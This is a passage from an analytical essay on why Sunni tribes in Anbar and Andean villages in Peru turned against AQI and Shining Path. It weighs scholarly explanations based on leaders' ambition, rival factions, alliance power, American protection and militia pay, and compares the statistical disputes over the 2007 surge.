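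This reading depends on the movement having been small when it began. In September 2006 Long War Journal's *A large majority of the Anbar tribes vow to fight al Qaeda* (2006) relayed a New York Times report that 25 of the province's 31 tribes had organised against AQI and could raise 30,000 men. Lynch (2017), in *What Do We Really Know About the Anbar Awakening?*, summarises Malkasian's account, in which the Awakening began as an opportunistic commitment by three families. Orton (2018), in *Reviewing the Iraqi Surge and Awakening*, identifies them as Sattar and his brother Ahmed from the Albu Risha, a father and son from the Albu Ali Jassim, and a sheikh and a police colonel from the Albu Thiyab. Together they had a few hundred men. The figure of 30,000 came from sheikhs who had strong reasons to exaggerate, and signing a manifesto committed a tribe to very little.

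The first demand in the Awakening's charter was the removal of the provincial governor, Mamoun al-Alwani. He belonged to the Iraqi Islamic Party, which competed with the sheikhs for office. AQI was his enemy too and had been killing members of the provincial council. If the sheikhs had cared only about stopping AQI, they would have had little reason to demand his removal first. Ashlar reports that they elected Sattar governor in his place at their meeting on 14 September.

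In *Anbar's Illusions*, Malkasian (2017) also disputes the abuse view. He accepts that AQI was brutal but says that it had real support in the province and that resistance to it began before its worst atrocities. By his account, AQI killed relatively few Sunni civilians who had no connection with the Americans or the government, while Shia death squads and government forces killed far more. He says many Sunnis saw AQI as one of the few groups on their side. Sattar told an interviewer in September 2006 that people were fed up with killers who had posed as liberators, but Malkasian regards statements like this as the public version of a less idealistic motive.

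Ambition was not enough, however, because earlier alliances of ambitious men had collapsed. Crane (2018), reviewing the book, notes that Malkasian emphasizes the cohesion of the tribes that opposed AQI in 2006. These tribes kept fighting through losses that had broken others. AQI made this easier. It had previously played members of rebellious tribes against one another, but this time it only retaliated, according to a 2018 review of the book by Musings on Iraq. Cohesion is an awkward explanation, though, because the main evidence that the tribes were cohesive is that they did not break. Their cohesion also did not last. Malkasian told Musings on Iraq in 2018 that the sheikhs later fell out over money and power.

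### Rebels who lose to other rebels

In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, the political scientist Paul Staniland (2012) offers a version of this view in which survival matters more than profit. He calls the process "fratricidal flipping". It starts when insurgent factions from the same ethnic group compete for money, recruits or prestige, and one begins killing the other's members. The losing faction's members cannot easily go home, because their rivals know who they are and where they live. Only the state is strong enough to protect them, so their leaders turn to an enemy they may have fought for years. The state gains men who know the insurgency from the inside.

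Staniland developed the idea from the Sunni case in Iraq, so Iraq cannot be used to test it. He tested it by comparing insurgent groups in Kashmir and Sri Lanka, where some joined the government and others fighting the same state in the same war did not. Defections should follow changes in what the government offered if those offers were the main cause, whereas the groups furthest from their rivals in belief should be the ones to defect if the main cause was ideology.

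In Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers set out in 1986 to destroy the other armed Tamil groups, and survivors of several of these groups later fought on the government's side. In Kashmir, the largest militant group, Hizbul Mujahideen, attacked its rivals in the early 1990s, and by the mid-1990s former militants were working with Indian forces as a much-feared militia. Staniland concluded from fieldwork and the documentary record that killing between factions was the main trigger for defection. Government policy played a secondary role by making defection easier for factions that already wanted it, and deep ideological disagreements mattered surprisingly little.

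A post on the political science site Good Authority explains why the killing makes defection more likely. Defection is rarer than quitting or informing in secret because a defector switches sides openly, which gives his former comrades a reason to kill him. If they are already trying to kill him, he has much less to lose by defecting. The theory also allows for emotion, since feuds produce anger and a sense of betrayal.

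Such killing was common in Anbar. In 2006 AQI began demanding that members of allied groups swear loyalty to its leadership. The brothers who led Harakat al-Islamiyah, a small group around Ramadi, refused. AQI planted bombs near their home, and other leaders of the group took the oath and told AQI where the group's members were. The brothers fled in late May. The 1920 Revolution Brigades, a much larger nationalist group, had split into four by August, partly over whether to work with AQI. But the theory covers only factions that AQI was already attacking, so it does not explain why tribes that had kept out of the fighting joined the Awakening later in the year.

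### Losing Baghdad

Lindsay and Long argue that the Sunnis turned to the Americans to remove AQI, stop the advance of Shia militias and get better terms after the war. In February 2006 AQI bombed the Golden Mosque in Samarra, a Shia shrine, and sectarian war broke out in Baghdad. Shia militias drove Sunnis out of mixed neighbourhoods and then attacked Sunni ones. Sunni insurgents were now fighting the militias, the Americans and often AQI at once, and they were losing. Sunnis in Anbar, in Lindsay and Long's view, had a strong reason to keep the expulsions from spreading beyond Baghdad.

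This would help explain what changed between the winter of 2005–06, when AQI's murders cowed the tribes, and the following September. The abuse view cannot easily explain that change. The sectarian war is a plausible explanation. Polls in Anbar during 2006 found that 80 per cent of people thought civil war likely and at least 77 per cent regarded the government as illegitimate. That April the army told 1,017 new recruits from the province, most of them from Fallujah, that many would serve elsewhere. About 600 threw down their uniforms and refused to go, and many told US officers they would be attacked if they left Anbar. Fallujah's mayor supported them, saying he was still receiving corpses from Baghdad.

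For several years, fear of Shia rule also pushed people towards AQI. It could turn them against AQI only if they concluded that AQI could not protect them, or that its attacks on Shia civilians were provoking the militias to attack Sunnis. Sunnis in Baghdad could see this for themselves. Ramadi had almost no Shia residents and no militia threatening the city, so the argument explains the spread of the Sons of Iraq in 2007 better than it explains Sattar's decision in 2006. Lindsay and Long use it mainly to explain that later growth, as part of a wider dispute over whether the surge needed extra troops.

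### Alliances that follow power

Fotini Christia's theory in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) could cover all these cases. She studied the wars in Afghanistan and Bosnia closely, then tested her argument on 53 civil wars with more than two sides. Groups that shared a religion or language often fought each other, and sworn enemies became allies within days. The distribution of power among the groups, and among the factions inside them, predicted their alliances better than identity did.

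She starts from the premise that no authority can enforce a bargain between armed groups. Such groups want to profit from the war as well as survive it, according to a passage of hers quoted in a scholars' roundtable published by ISSF. Each group therefore needs partners strong enough to help it win, but not so strong that they could take everything after the victory. When one member of an alliance grows much stronger than the rest, the weaker members have reason to leave, even if the alliance is winning.

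By the summer of 2006 AQI was strong enough to dominate the sheikhs who allied with it. It had absorbed or marginalised other insurgent groups and taken over the sheikhs' businesses, and its fighters spoke of Ramadi as the capital of a future caliphate. The Americans were stronger still, but if McCary is right, some sheikhs did not expect them to stay. By Christia's reasoning, that expectation made the Americans the safer ally.

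Leaders who change allies for reasons of power still have to justify the switch to their followers. In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars*, Christia argues that they look for a trait they share with the new ally but not the new enemy, and build a story around it. Fighters respond more readily to such stories than to talk of relative power. The Awakening's leaders described AQI as a foreign organisation. AQI's leaders were foreign, but most of its fighters in Anbar were Iraqi and, like the tribesmen, nearly all were Sunni Arabs. The sheikhs had known about the foreigners since 2003 and began to object publicly once they wanted to fight AQI.

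The theory is weak in a case like this one because it can account for a weak group either resisting a strong one or joining it, unless one can say beforehand at what point an ally becomes too strong. That is difficult because power is hard to measure from outside. Most of Anbar's tribes had joined AQI, and the Albu Fahad went back to it after their sheikh's murder. Christia thinks identity matters too, to both leaders and followers, according to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*.

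### Who changed sides and who stayed

If abuse caused the revolt, the communities that AQI had treated worst should have rebelled first. If leaders were instead trying to regain power and income, the first to rebel should have been those whose income AQI had taken, especially those with little to lose under the old order. Tribes that had gained from AQI's rise should also have stayed with it however cruel it was to others, so on this view the general level of suffering should predict very little about who rebelled.

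The tribes divided partly along these lines. In late summer 2006 the Albu Ali Jassim were at war with the Albu Ubayd, who sided with AQI. The Albu Issa, near Fallujah, split internally. The US study that Ashlar quotes reports that the Manasir and Albu Hadir sub-tribes supported the Americans and their allies, while the Fuhaylat and Olyhat supported AQI, as did the neighbouring Zobai tribe. The wealthier sub-tribes sided with the Americans. AQI had won over many members of the poorer ones by promising them money and power against their more privileged neighbours. The Awakening's founding council of 41 sheikhs included nobody from the Albu Issa or the Zobai.

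AQI's cruelty alone does not easily explain this pattern, since cousins living a few miles apart chose opposite sides. AQI took power from some families and offered it to others, who had good reason to defend AQI. Some of the rivalry was within AQI, where one leader killed three others in early September to settle a tribal dispute.

However, abuse and displacement are hard to separate, because AQI mostly abused the people it was displacing. It killed sheikhs who resisted its takeover of their businesses or sent men to join the police. Sattar had lost both income and close relatives to AQI. The Albu Mahal's revolt in 2005 is better evidence for this view, because the quarrel was over territory and smuggling, but AQI used violence to get what it wanted there too.

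Broader evidence also suggests that violence matters. *Ethnic Defection in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2008) examined people who join forces fighting rebels of their own ethnic group. It found that the best predictors of this were how far each side controlled the territory and how much violence the insurgents had already used. The link with territorial control suggests that protection and opportunity matter. The link with earlier violence is hard to reconcile with the claim that suffering predicts nothing, although it does not show whether the violence moved ordinary people or their leaders.

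### Peruvian villages without warlords

This view fits Peru poorly. Village officials in Ayacucho had no smuggling routes, private forces or confederations of kin, and communal offices usually passed from one household head to another. Officials who lost their posts to Shining Path lost standing, and often their lives, but they did not have several hundred armed men to offer the army in return for a contract. Shining Path also was not destroying a rival rebel group whose survivors needed a protector.

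The first patrols in the Apurímac valley came from Chiquintirca and Anchihuay, not from the farmers' federation, which had already collapsed when the valley organised in 1984. The federation's leaders would be the obvious candidates for displaced men trying to regain their position, because it was the nearest thing to an organised economic interest.

The loss of authority is more relevant to Peru than the loss of income. Shining Path put teenagers and students in charge of their elders and killed officials who refused to step down. In Vinchos, village leaders planned the uprising, and many of them had once sympathised with Shining Path. They resembled the Anbar sheikhs in this respect, though they had no prospect of a rich patron.

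Christia's emphasis on power helps explain some of the later revolts, but not the one in Sacsamarca. Villages along the river Cachi formed patrols in 1990, when Shining Path was visibly losing. People in Sacsamarca killed the local Shining Path commanders in February 1983, and two months later the group was still strong enough to carry out the Lucanamarca massacre. If the people of Sacsamarca had merely been waiting to see which side would win, they would have waited longer.

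### Why followers fought

Even in Anbar, a sheikh's motives do not explain why other men risked their lives for him, since a policeman in Ramadi did not regain a smuggling route by fighting. Sheikhs could not simply order their tribes to fight, because Saddam's modernising policies had weakened their authority and many people in the towns listened to their imams first. Fasal al-Gaoud, a former governor of Anbar, tried to get his tribesmen to side with the Americans after the invasion, but according to Musings on Iraq, many of them abandoned him and joined the insurgency.

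Scholars who stress leaders' ambitions reply that a sheikh with a patron could give his followers reasons of their own to follow him. US officers in Ramadi used tribal leaders to pay for work such as clearing rubble, so that the leaders could buy their men's loyalty. Malkasian reports that the Americans spent $5 million on such projects there in the twelve months before August 2006 and $10 million between then and March 2007, which is about three times as much per month. The Marine general John Allen dropped the usual bidding for reconstruction contracts and gave them to sheikhs, who handed out the jobs.

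The recruits also cared about where they served and under whom. The men who mutinied in April 2006 had enlisted willingly when they thought they would stay near home. In a poll of people in Ramadi, 69 per cent strongly agreed that the tribes were a good source of security, while 81 per cent strongly disagreed that the Iraqi army was. A local police force under a local sheikh met an existing demand, which helps explain why men joined and means that the sheikhs' ambitions were only part of the cause.

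In *Two Awakenings, One Process*, Diane Maye (2018) compares the Awakenings in Anbar and Baghdad and argues that an individual leader changes sides first, and the wider community follows when it believes he is succeeding. She considers the period between these steps critical for an outside force, because the leader is exposed and most of his potential followers are undecided. Sattar already had a business to recover in 2005, when his alliance with the Islamic Army failed and AQI killed his relatives, so ambition cannot explain why he got through that period in 2006.

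## The view that outside protection decided which revolts survived

Scholars who stress outside protection think Sattar's revolt survived its first months because American troops were close enough to defend it. Many people in Anbar had wanted to be rid of AQI well before September 2006, and some of their leaders had turned against it. AQI killed those leaders, and their followers gave up. In Ramadi, American troops finally kept enough of the rebels alive for others to join them.

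Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro (2012) make the fullest case for this view in *Testing the Surge*. They try to explain why violence in Iraq fell so quickly in 2007, when US military deaths dropped from 126 in May to 23 in December and civilian deaths from more than 1,700 a month to about 500. Other writers had credited either the surge or the Awakening. Biddle and his coauthors argue that both were necessary, because American troops protected the Sunnis who changed sides, and those Sunnis told the troops where to find the remaining insurgents.

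Their evidence comes mainly from a declassified military log of 193,264 violent incidents between February 2004 and December 2008, which gives the place, date and type of each. They also interviewed seventy American and allied officers who had served in Iraq between 2006 and 2008. The officers had worked in 22 of the 25 districts that accounted for 90 per cent of the incidents in 2006. Because they interviewed foreign officers rather than Iraqis, the study is better evidence of what happened to Sunnis who changed sides than of why they changed.

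### Four revolts before the Awakening

Sunnis in Anbar tried at least four times between 2004 and early 2006 to break with AQI and work with the Americans. Biddle and colleagues write that each attempt began in a similar way, when tribal leaders alienated by AQI's brutal methods agreed to defend their own communities in return for American or Iraqi government money.

The Albu Nimr, a large and cohesive tribe with members from Anbar to Baghdad, approached US forces in early 2004. They offered men for local police and civil defence units and wanted money, weapons and support. The US military assigned them one Special Forces team of a dozen soldiers, because most of its other troops in Anbar were occupied with Fallujah. Relations worsened when the Americans asked the tribe to help in Fallujah and it declined. In mid-2004 AQI began serious attacks on the tribe. It killed many of the men, others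 drifted away, and the alliance collapsed.

The Albu Mahal rose against AQI around al-Qaim in the spring of 2005, when AQI was moving into their territory and their smuggling business. With some of the Albu Nimr from Hit, they formed a militia, the Hamza Brigade. AQI fought back, and by May the brigade was asking for American help. US forces mounted an operation near al-Qaim but didn't coordinate it with the brigade, whose leaders complained that the Americans were leaving them exposed to AQI. By September AQI had driven the brigade out of al-Qaim. It dissolved, and the men who wanted to keep fighting withdrew to Aqashat.

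That autumn, US Special Forces trained and equipped between 45 and 60 Sunnis, many of them reportedly survivors of the Hamza Brigade. These men, the Desert Protectors, took part in Operation Steel Curtain, in which US forces cleared al-Qaim in November. The programme then fed local recruits, perhaps 1,000 at its peak, into the Iraqi army and police. They had joined to defend their home area, and when the coalition insisted that they also serve elsewhere, about a third resigned and the programme largely broke up.

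The Anbar People's Council, formed around Ramadi in late 2005, most resembled the later Awakening. Seventeen tribal elders, mostly from the Albu Fahad, organised it, and many of its members were insurgents from the nationalist 1920 Revolution Brigades. They resented AQI's crimes and its seizure of local smuggling income. On 28 November they decided to break with AQI and began sending their tribesmen into the police. The Americans accepted the recruits but did not protect the elders. AQI retaliated by bombing police recruits in January. By the end of the month it had also murdered almost half the founders, including the Albu Fahad's leader, Sheikh Naser, and the council disbanded.

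These four cases are the closest thing in either country to a test of whether abuse is enough to bring an armed group down. In Anbar, abuse was enough to start a revolt but not to sustain one. The People's Council is the most useful comparison because it drew on the same city and grievances as the Awakening only eight months earlier, and had a much wider following than Sattar's Albu Risha. Its members also took great personal risks, so it did not fail for lack of courage or anger.

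The comparison is not clean, however. In the time between the two movements, sectarian war broke out in Baghdad, which gave Sunnis a new reason to want American help. If Malkasian is right, the tribes that rose in 2006 were also more cohesive. The Desert Protectors broke up over where they would have to serve, not because AQI destroyed them. Biddle and colleagues accordingly blame counterattack for at least three of the four failures, but not for all four.

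Lindsay and Long dispute how badly two of the cases failed. They point out that the Albu Nimr went on working with Special Forces around Hit and had supplied hundreds of police recruits by 2006. They write that Steel Curtain defeated AQI in al-Qaim so thoroughly that it never recovered there, and that many of the Desert Protectors simply joined the local police and went on fighting it. One Marine battalion was responsible for the whole area. Other sheikhs later told the Americans that al-Qaim had been an important precedent for Ramadi.

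Biddle and colleagues reply that none of these movements spread, and that none survived as an organisation for more than six months. This is true, and it matters for their question of why violence fell across Iraq. But al-Qaim is better evidence than they allow on the narrower question of whether protection decides if a revolt survives. The Albu Mahal fought AQI in the summer of 2005 without coordinated American help and lost their town. A few months later, some of the same men fought AQI there again, this time alongside US troops, and won. Their grievance had not changed, and the sectarian war in Baghdad had not yet begun.

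### AQI's retaliation in 2006 and 2007

AQI attacked the Awakening much as it had attacked the earlier revolts. Officers told Biddle and colleagues that insurgents had assassinated leaders of the Sons of Iraq or fought long gun battles with their units in a dozen places, including Ramadi, Haditha, Tikrit and Kirkuk. The insurgents also bombed recruitment drives and checkpoints. Sattar's murder in September 2007 was part of this campaign. The People's Council had collapsed after losing its leaders, but the Awakening kept growing after losing its founder because by then US troops were beside it in most of the places where it fought.

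The location of those troops was important. Before 2007 most American units lived on large fortified bases and patrolled in vehicles. They were slow to reach a tribe under attack, and they could not protect defectors' families from AQI's assassins. A tribesman could hardly talk to a soldier without someone noticing. Small outposts a few streets away, like those MacFarland's brigade set up in Ramadi, made it easier for soldiers to respond and for people to speak to them.

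Protection also tended to increase once it had begun. Men who had fought beside AQI knew its members by name and could point out its safe houses, bomb workshops and roadside bombs. US troops used this information to kill or capture the people who would otherwise have taken revenge, which made it safer for the next group to change sides and more dangerous to remain an insurgent. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, the three scholars wrote that the crucial American contribution was combat power to protect Sunnis from their former allies, and that development aid probably helped only a little.

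In the countryside around Fallujah, US forces were present but did not protect the population. According to Knarr and colleagues, Sheikh Mishan of the Jumayli tribe told a Marine general in 2007 that the Americans had taken away the tribes' weapons and then left them undefended. Another sheikh recalled that most people had begun to think AQI worked for the Americans, since US forces knew about its brutality and seemed to tolerate it. The suspicion was false, but it was a reasonable guess for people who had watched a powerful army do nothing. Mishan was in Jordan, and the Marines had to make the town of Karmah safe enough for him to live in before he could return and rally his tribe there.

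AQI may have used violence to hold on to its own members as well as to frighten people. Joe L'Etoile, who commanded a Marine battalion near Fallujah, told Knarr and colleagues about a sheikh's twelve-year-old son whom AQI had "slaughtered like a lamb". By then, he said, tribesmen in AQI's ranks were tired of the war and wanted to make peace with their sheikhs and go home, but the murder tainted everyone associated with AQI, so none of them could be reconciled. If he is right, an atrocity that drove some of the population towards the Americans also kept AQI's local members from leaving. This is only one officer's inference, but it would explain why AQI, while losing support, went on committing acts that seemed certain to lose it more.

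### Trends before and after the local units formed

If protection and side-switching reinforced each other, violence should have fallen faster in a place once its Sunnis had changed sides. Biddle and colleagues tested this in 38 areas of operation, the zones the military assigned to particular units, where they could date when the first Sons of Iraq group formed. They expressed each month's incidents as a percentage of the area's worst month, then fitted one straight line to the three months before the group formed and another to the three months after. The slope of each line gives the average change per month, so an area that went from 80 per cent of its worst month to 74 per cent over three months was improving by two points a month.

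In 24 of the 38 areas (63 per cent), the trend in violence improved after the local group formed. Violence had been falling by an average of 2.5 points a month and afterwards fell by 5.8. In Baghdad and Anbar, the trend improved in 17 of 24 areas. Biddle and colleagues calculate that if violence had kept falling at about the earlier rate, it would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the last surge brigades left in July 2008.

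They also report that in all 19 areas where violence was still rising when the group formed, it then began to fall. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because violence fluctuates from month to month. In areas chosen because violence has been rising, it will often fall next regardless of what anyone does.

Only three of the 38 areas clearly supported the idea that the surge could have worked without the Sons of Iraq. In four more, troops reduced violence without much local help, but at densities the Americans could not have matched elsewhere. The operations in parts of Diyala province in late 2007 and early 2008 used about 25,000 American and 50,000 Iraqi troops, more than three times as many per resident as in Iraq as a whole.

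Biddle and colleagues think it unlikely that the surge produced the Sons of Iraq by convincing Sunnis that they were losing and should stop fighting. When the local groups formed, violence in their areas still averaged 97 per cent of its level in the last four months of 2006, and in 15 areas it was higher. Insurgents who could still do that much damage had not been beaten by the surge, which they knew was temporary. They had more to fear from the Shia militias, who were not going to leave.

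They also reject the argument that violence fell because Sunnis and Shia had finished separating. For most of 2006, Sunni districts had more attacks than mixed ones, and Anbar's population was almost entirely Sunni to begin with. In Baghdad, Shia militias had taken perhaps half of the large Sunni area in the west of the city by mid-2007, when the killing began to decline, so they had not run out of targets.

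### What the critics found in the same figures

Much of the dispute over these results is about how to read uneven trends in violence. Hagan and colleagues, sociologists at Northwestern University, re-examined eight of the 24 areas that had counted in favour of the theory. In each, violence was already falling before the Sons of Iraq appeared, and they saw no sudden drop afterwards. Without those eight, only 42 per cent of the areas support the theory. In the Baghdad neighbourhood of Karkh, for example, violence had fallen to about its later level months before the local group formed, but a straight line drawn through the curve hid this.

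They also objected to the choice of areas. Every area in the sample had a Sons of Iraq group at some point, and only one was a Baghdad neighbourhood east of the river Tigris. The sample left out Sadr City, the stronghold of the Mahdi Army, the largest Shia militia. Hagan and colleagues give more of the credit for the fall in violence to the militia's leader, Muqtada al-Sadr, who declared a cease-fire at the end of August 2007. The monitoring group Iraq Body Count recorded 2,390 civilian deaths that August and 1,287 in September. In a national survey taken just before the cease-fire, 24 per cent of Iraqis said that security in their neighbourhood had improved over the previous six months, compared with 46 per cent the following March.

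Biddle and colleagues answered much of this well. They pointed out that the critics had re-examined only areas that supported the theory, so a recount could only lower the number of supporting areas. Judging each area by eye also lets the observer choose the result. In al-Hillah, south of Baghdad, violence turned sharply downwards if you compare the two months before and after the local group formed, but hardly changed if you compare the four months before and after. They had therefore applied the same rule everywhere and repeated the calculation for every period up to twelve months. The three-month version they published gave the weakest support for their theory.

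Their answer on the cease-fire is also persuasive. On 14 August 2007 bombers killed more than 500 people in Yazidi communities in Sinjar, in the far north-west, where the Mahdi Army had no fighters. Excluding that attack, deaths fell by 591 between July and August and by 462 between August and September. The decline had begun before Sadr announced the cease-fire and did not speed up afterward. They agree the cease-fire helped, but think Sadr called it partly because the Sunni realignment had freed American troops to fight him, though nobody has good evidence of his reasons.

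A more damaging criticism came from two Canadian defence scientists, Minkov and Tikuisis (2017). *Revisiting The 2007 Surge In Iraq* used the same incident log and found that in 30 of the 38 areas, violence peaked before the Sons of Iraq appeared, on average six and a half months earlier. In 17 areas the peak came before 2007, when Bush had not yet announced the surge. Civilian deaths followed a similar course, peaking in December 2006 according to Musings on Iraq (2012). Minkov and Tikuisis conclude that the war had turned by the end of 2006 and that the surge was unnecessary.

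Minkov and Tikuisis also tested whether the difference between the average slopes could be due to chance, which Biddle and colleagues had not done. The slopes varied so much from area to area that a gap this large would turn up about 27 times in 100 even if the local groups had made no difference. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5. They then left out the month in which each group formed, because it had counted as both "before" and "after". The difference was still not significant over any period from three to eight months. It became significant over nine to twelve months, which Minkov and Tikuisis take as a sign that the real turning point came before the local groups formed.

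This weakens the statistical case considerably, but it does not show that the Sons of Iraq had no effect, because a test on 38 areas with such varied trends could easily miss a real one. The early peaks are also weaker evidence than they look, because an area can pass its worst month and stay almost as violent for a long time, as the 97 per cent figure suggests many of these did. Minkov and Tikuisis assume that violence would have kept falling without the extra troops, with no more direct evidence than their opponents have for the opposite.

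The dates are another weakness. Lindsay and Long note that the US command was reporting a successful "neighbourhood watch" in Muqdadiyah, a district of Diyala, in early 2007, but Biddle and colleagues date the Sons of Iraq there to February 2008. Many such groups existed before the name came into use, so some officers may have given the date when the name was adopted rather than when cooperation began. If so, the "before" period in some areas included months when local people were already helping.

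Minkov and Tikuisis do not count three areas of Anbar where violence fell faster after the local group formed. This happened in central Ramadi in October 2006, in Khalidiyah that December and in Tamim in January 2007. They are right to exclude these areas from a test of the surge, which came too late to be responsible. But central Ramadi is one of the most relevant places in the sample for a test of protection, because American outposts were already going up in the city when its tribes changed sides.

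### How many troops, and doing what

None of these writers thinks the Sunnis who changed sides could have managed without American help. Biddle and colleagues observe that both sets of critics in the 2013 exchange gave US forces an important part in the outcome, and that nobody in it thought the surge was sufficient by itself. The writers still disagree about whether the help had to include 30,000 more soldiers, and whether it had to come from small bases among the population.

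Lindsay and Long answer no to both questions. Anbar turned before the surge, and most of the few surge troops sent there spent their time looking for remnants of AQI in remote places such as Lake Tharthar. They think the rebels needed things a tribe cannot supply, such as armour, artillery, aircraft, communications and technical intelligence, along with money and help from the CIA, and that a modest number of troops could provide these. The Americans gave the People's Council no support, and it does not seem to have asked for any. Within months US officers in Ramadi were working closely with Sattar, which suggests to Lindsay and Long that the Americans could have helped the council too if both sides had been willing.

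The number of coalition troops in Iraq as a whole did not decide whether a revolt in Ramadi survived. Minkov and Tikuisis show that coalition strength reached 183,000 in December 2005 and that the surge only brought it back to about that level. AQI therefore destroyed the People's Council when foreign troop numbers were at their peak. The total had dropped to 146,900 by the summer of 2006 and was still only 157,000 in September, when the Awakening began.

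The number of troops nearby may have decided which revolts survived. Before the surge, Anbar had five times as many conventional troops per head as Baghdad. Lindsay and Long supplied this figure, but Biddle and colleagues use it to argue against them that what worked in Anbar with that many soldiers might not have worked in Baghdad without reinforcements. The surge also helped around Fallujah, where insurgents had fled to escape the tribal revolts further west. Knarr and colleagues report that the US regiment there received two extra battalions in 2007.

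The question of methods is harder to settle. In Diyala, where American units relied on large operations with heavy firepower, villagers near Khan Bani Saad told Long that US troops had stayed in an outpost for about a month and then moved on. AQI came back almost at once, so the brief protection did little for the people who stayed behind. Lindsay and Long use the story to show that the new methods were far from universal in 2007, yet local groups formed across Iraq.

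Biddle and colleagues suspect that the surge's methods mattered more than its troop numbers, since it added less than 15 per cent to total foreign and Iraqi forces. They don't claim more than that, because methods and numbers changed at the same time and nobody systematically recorded how each unit fought.

### The first reprisals in Ayacucho

In Peru, the first communities to kill Shining Path cadres had hardly any protection, and the party punished them to deter others. Uchuraccay lost more than a hundred people to these reprisals, according to *Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)*.

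The revolt around Sacsamarca a month later shows how much could depend on when help arrived. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Exhumations in Lucanamarca* describes what happened. On 16 February villagers killed two Shining Path leaders, but two others escaped and raised the alarm, and the villagers sent a man to tell the army. That afternoon Shining Path took thirty villagers to the nearby town of Huancasancos, where a "people's trial" sentenced them all to death, half by shooting and half in a baker's oven. Some were already in the oven when three helicopters landed with *sinchis*, a police unit. The Shining Path men fled and the police freed the prisoners, but the police also came out of the helicopters firing and killed six innocent people. Sacsamarca's new authorities then asked for weapons, and the police refused.

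Lucanamarca, a herding district in the same province, joined the revolt in March. Its leaders agreed with those of Sacsamarca and Huancasancos to fight the party. On 27 March they caught the party's local chief, Olegario Curitomay, and beat, shot and burned him in the town square. They expected revenge, so they sent a delegation to ask for soldiers, and a general gave them sixty. The soldiers were on the road on 3 April and reached the town at noon the next day.

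They were a day late. On the 3rd, between 80 and 100 people, some of them peasants whom the party had brought from other places, had crossed the district with axes, machetes and a few guns, killing herders and their families on the way. In the town, the villagers tried to hold a hill with sticks and slings, but the attackers opened fire. They killed 18 people in front of the church and were preparing to blow up the women with dynamite when a young man behind the bell tower shouted that the *sinchis* were coming. The attackers dropped the dynamite and left. The police did arrive an hour later, but went back to their base without pursuing anyone.

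Death certificates and relatives' testimony put the number of dead at 69. The often repeated figure of more than 80 comes from Guzmán, who said in an interview that the party's central leadership had itself planned the massacre. He described it as an answer to the army's use of peasants against the party, and wanted a reaction his enemies had not imagined. The party thus treated a few village killings as a threat to the whole war, much as AQI treated the police recruits in Ramadi.

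The massacre did not restore Shining Path's control, however. The *sinchis* had a base in the province from March and later put another in Lucanamarca itself, and residents and police together fought off further attacks. Protection therefore seems to have made the difference here as well, but the police in Lucanamarca also stole, raped women and killed many people, and when they were drunk everyone hid indoors. Degregori found that the state's forces did much of the killing elsewhere in Ayacucho too.

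### Chaca and Ccarhuahurán

Two communities in the same district, in the heights of Huanta, allow a comparison between villages with and without a garrison. Both resisted Shining Path. In August 1983 the naval infantry came to Ccarhuahurán, where self-defence groups already existed, and left a detachment of 36 men. Eight outlying settlements, about 600 families in all, moved there voluntarily. Seven neighbouring communities also chose to gather at Chaca, which had no military base.

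Chaca's patrol held out against several Shining Path attacks without soldiers beside it, so a revolt could survive without them. *Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)* focuses instead on how differently the patrols of Chaca and Ccarhuahurán behaved. Chaca's men mostly guarded their own village. Ccarhuahurán's went out with the marines to raid neighbouring communities, and were reputed to be more interested in loot than in finding Shining Path members. Part of this account comes from officials in Chaca, who may not have been fair to their neighbours, but the commission saw military bases have the same effect in other parts of Ayacucho and in Junín.

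Chaca counts against the strict version of the protection view but not against the idea behind it, because people there still needed a way to survive the party's revenge. They found one by crowding several communities into a single defended place. Refugees from ten other communities did the same in November 1983 at Ccarhuapampa, outside the town of Tambo, and people from Uchuraccay later joined them. In return for safety, they lived under a harsh regime in which the defence committee decided who could leave, issued passes and physically punished anyone who broke its rules.

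Gathering people together was not enough. The historian Lewis Taylor, quoted in *Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)*, found that the navy's settlements often received too little military protection and that Shining Path's cadres could work inside them and weaken their patrols. Unlike the people in many of these settlements, those at Chaca and Ccarhuahurán had decided to resist before anyone organised them.

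Villagers in the Andes could probably also do without soldiers more easily than the tribes in Ramadi could. Most of the attackers at Lucanamarca carried axes, machetes and knives, and a few hundred families behind a guarded perimeter had some chance against people with such weapons. They would have had much less chance against AQI, which could drive a large bomb into a police station and had members living among the tribes it wanted to punish.

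## The view that pay, weapons and compulsion produced the militias

By the spring of 2008 about 100,000 men were serving in the Sons of Iraq under more than 200 contracts with the US military. Biddle and colleagues put their pay at roughly $300 a month each. These figures support the view that the militias were recruited forces more than risings, and that the main cause was whoever paid for them or ordered their creation. Recruiters in Iraq mostly used money, while Peru's army had less money and used more force. Around 1990 Shining Path, human rights groups and several scholars all attributed Peru's peasant patrols largely to military pressure. But the anthropologist Mario Fumerton, who studied the patrols' own archives in the Apurímac valley, argues in *From Victims to Heroes* (2002) that the army there helped a movement that villagers had started.

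### Three hundred dollars a month

The pay was good by local standards. *An Economic Analysis of the Financial Records of al-Qa'ida in Iraq*, a 2010 RAND Corporation study of captured payrolls, puts average household income in Anbar at $6,177 a year. AQI paid its members' households an average of $1,331. A man in the Sons of Iraq earned about $3,600, more than half the average household's income and nearly three times what AQI paid.

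Steven Simon, a former White House official, gave the deals behind these wages much of the credit for the fall in violence. In *The Price of the Surge*, a 2008 essay in Foreign Affairs, he also credited sectarian expulsions, which had already separated many Sunnis from Shia, and restraint by the Shia militias. Simon wrote that a sheikh could keep as much as a fifth of each man's pay, so one with 200 fighters might make well over $100,000 a year. He worried most that the money strengthened tribal leaders and armed men who owed nothing to the government in Baghdad.

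His point about the sheikhs makes the figure of 100,000 for the Sons of Iraq poor evidence of how many people had turned against AQI. A leader whose income rose with every name on his list had reason to sign up men who had no quarrel with AQI, or to list men who did not exist. A 2011 audit by the US Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction put the programme's cost at about $370 million and found weak financial controls. Officers often handed the cash to a group's leader, with little record of how much reached his men.

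However, these contracts began only in mid-2007, after the failed revolts in Anbar and the Awakening in Ramadi. Money played some part in these earlier events too, since the first rebels had expected government funds and Ramadi's recruits received police pay. But the police were already hiring in January 2006, when AQI's bomb stopped recruitment for six months. Since police pay was offered both before and after that interruption, it does not explain why men stayed away in the spring and came forward in the summer.

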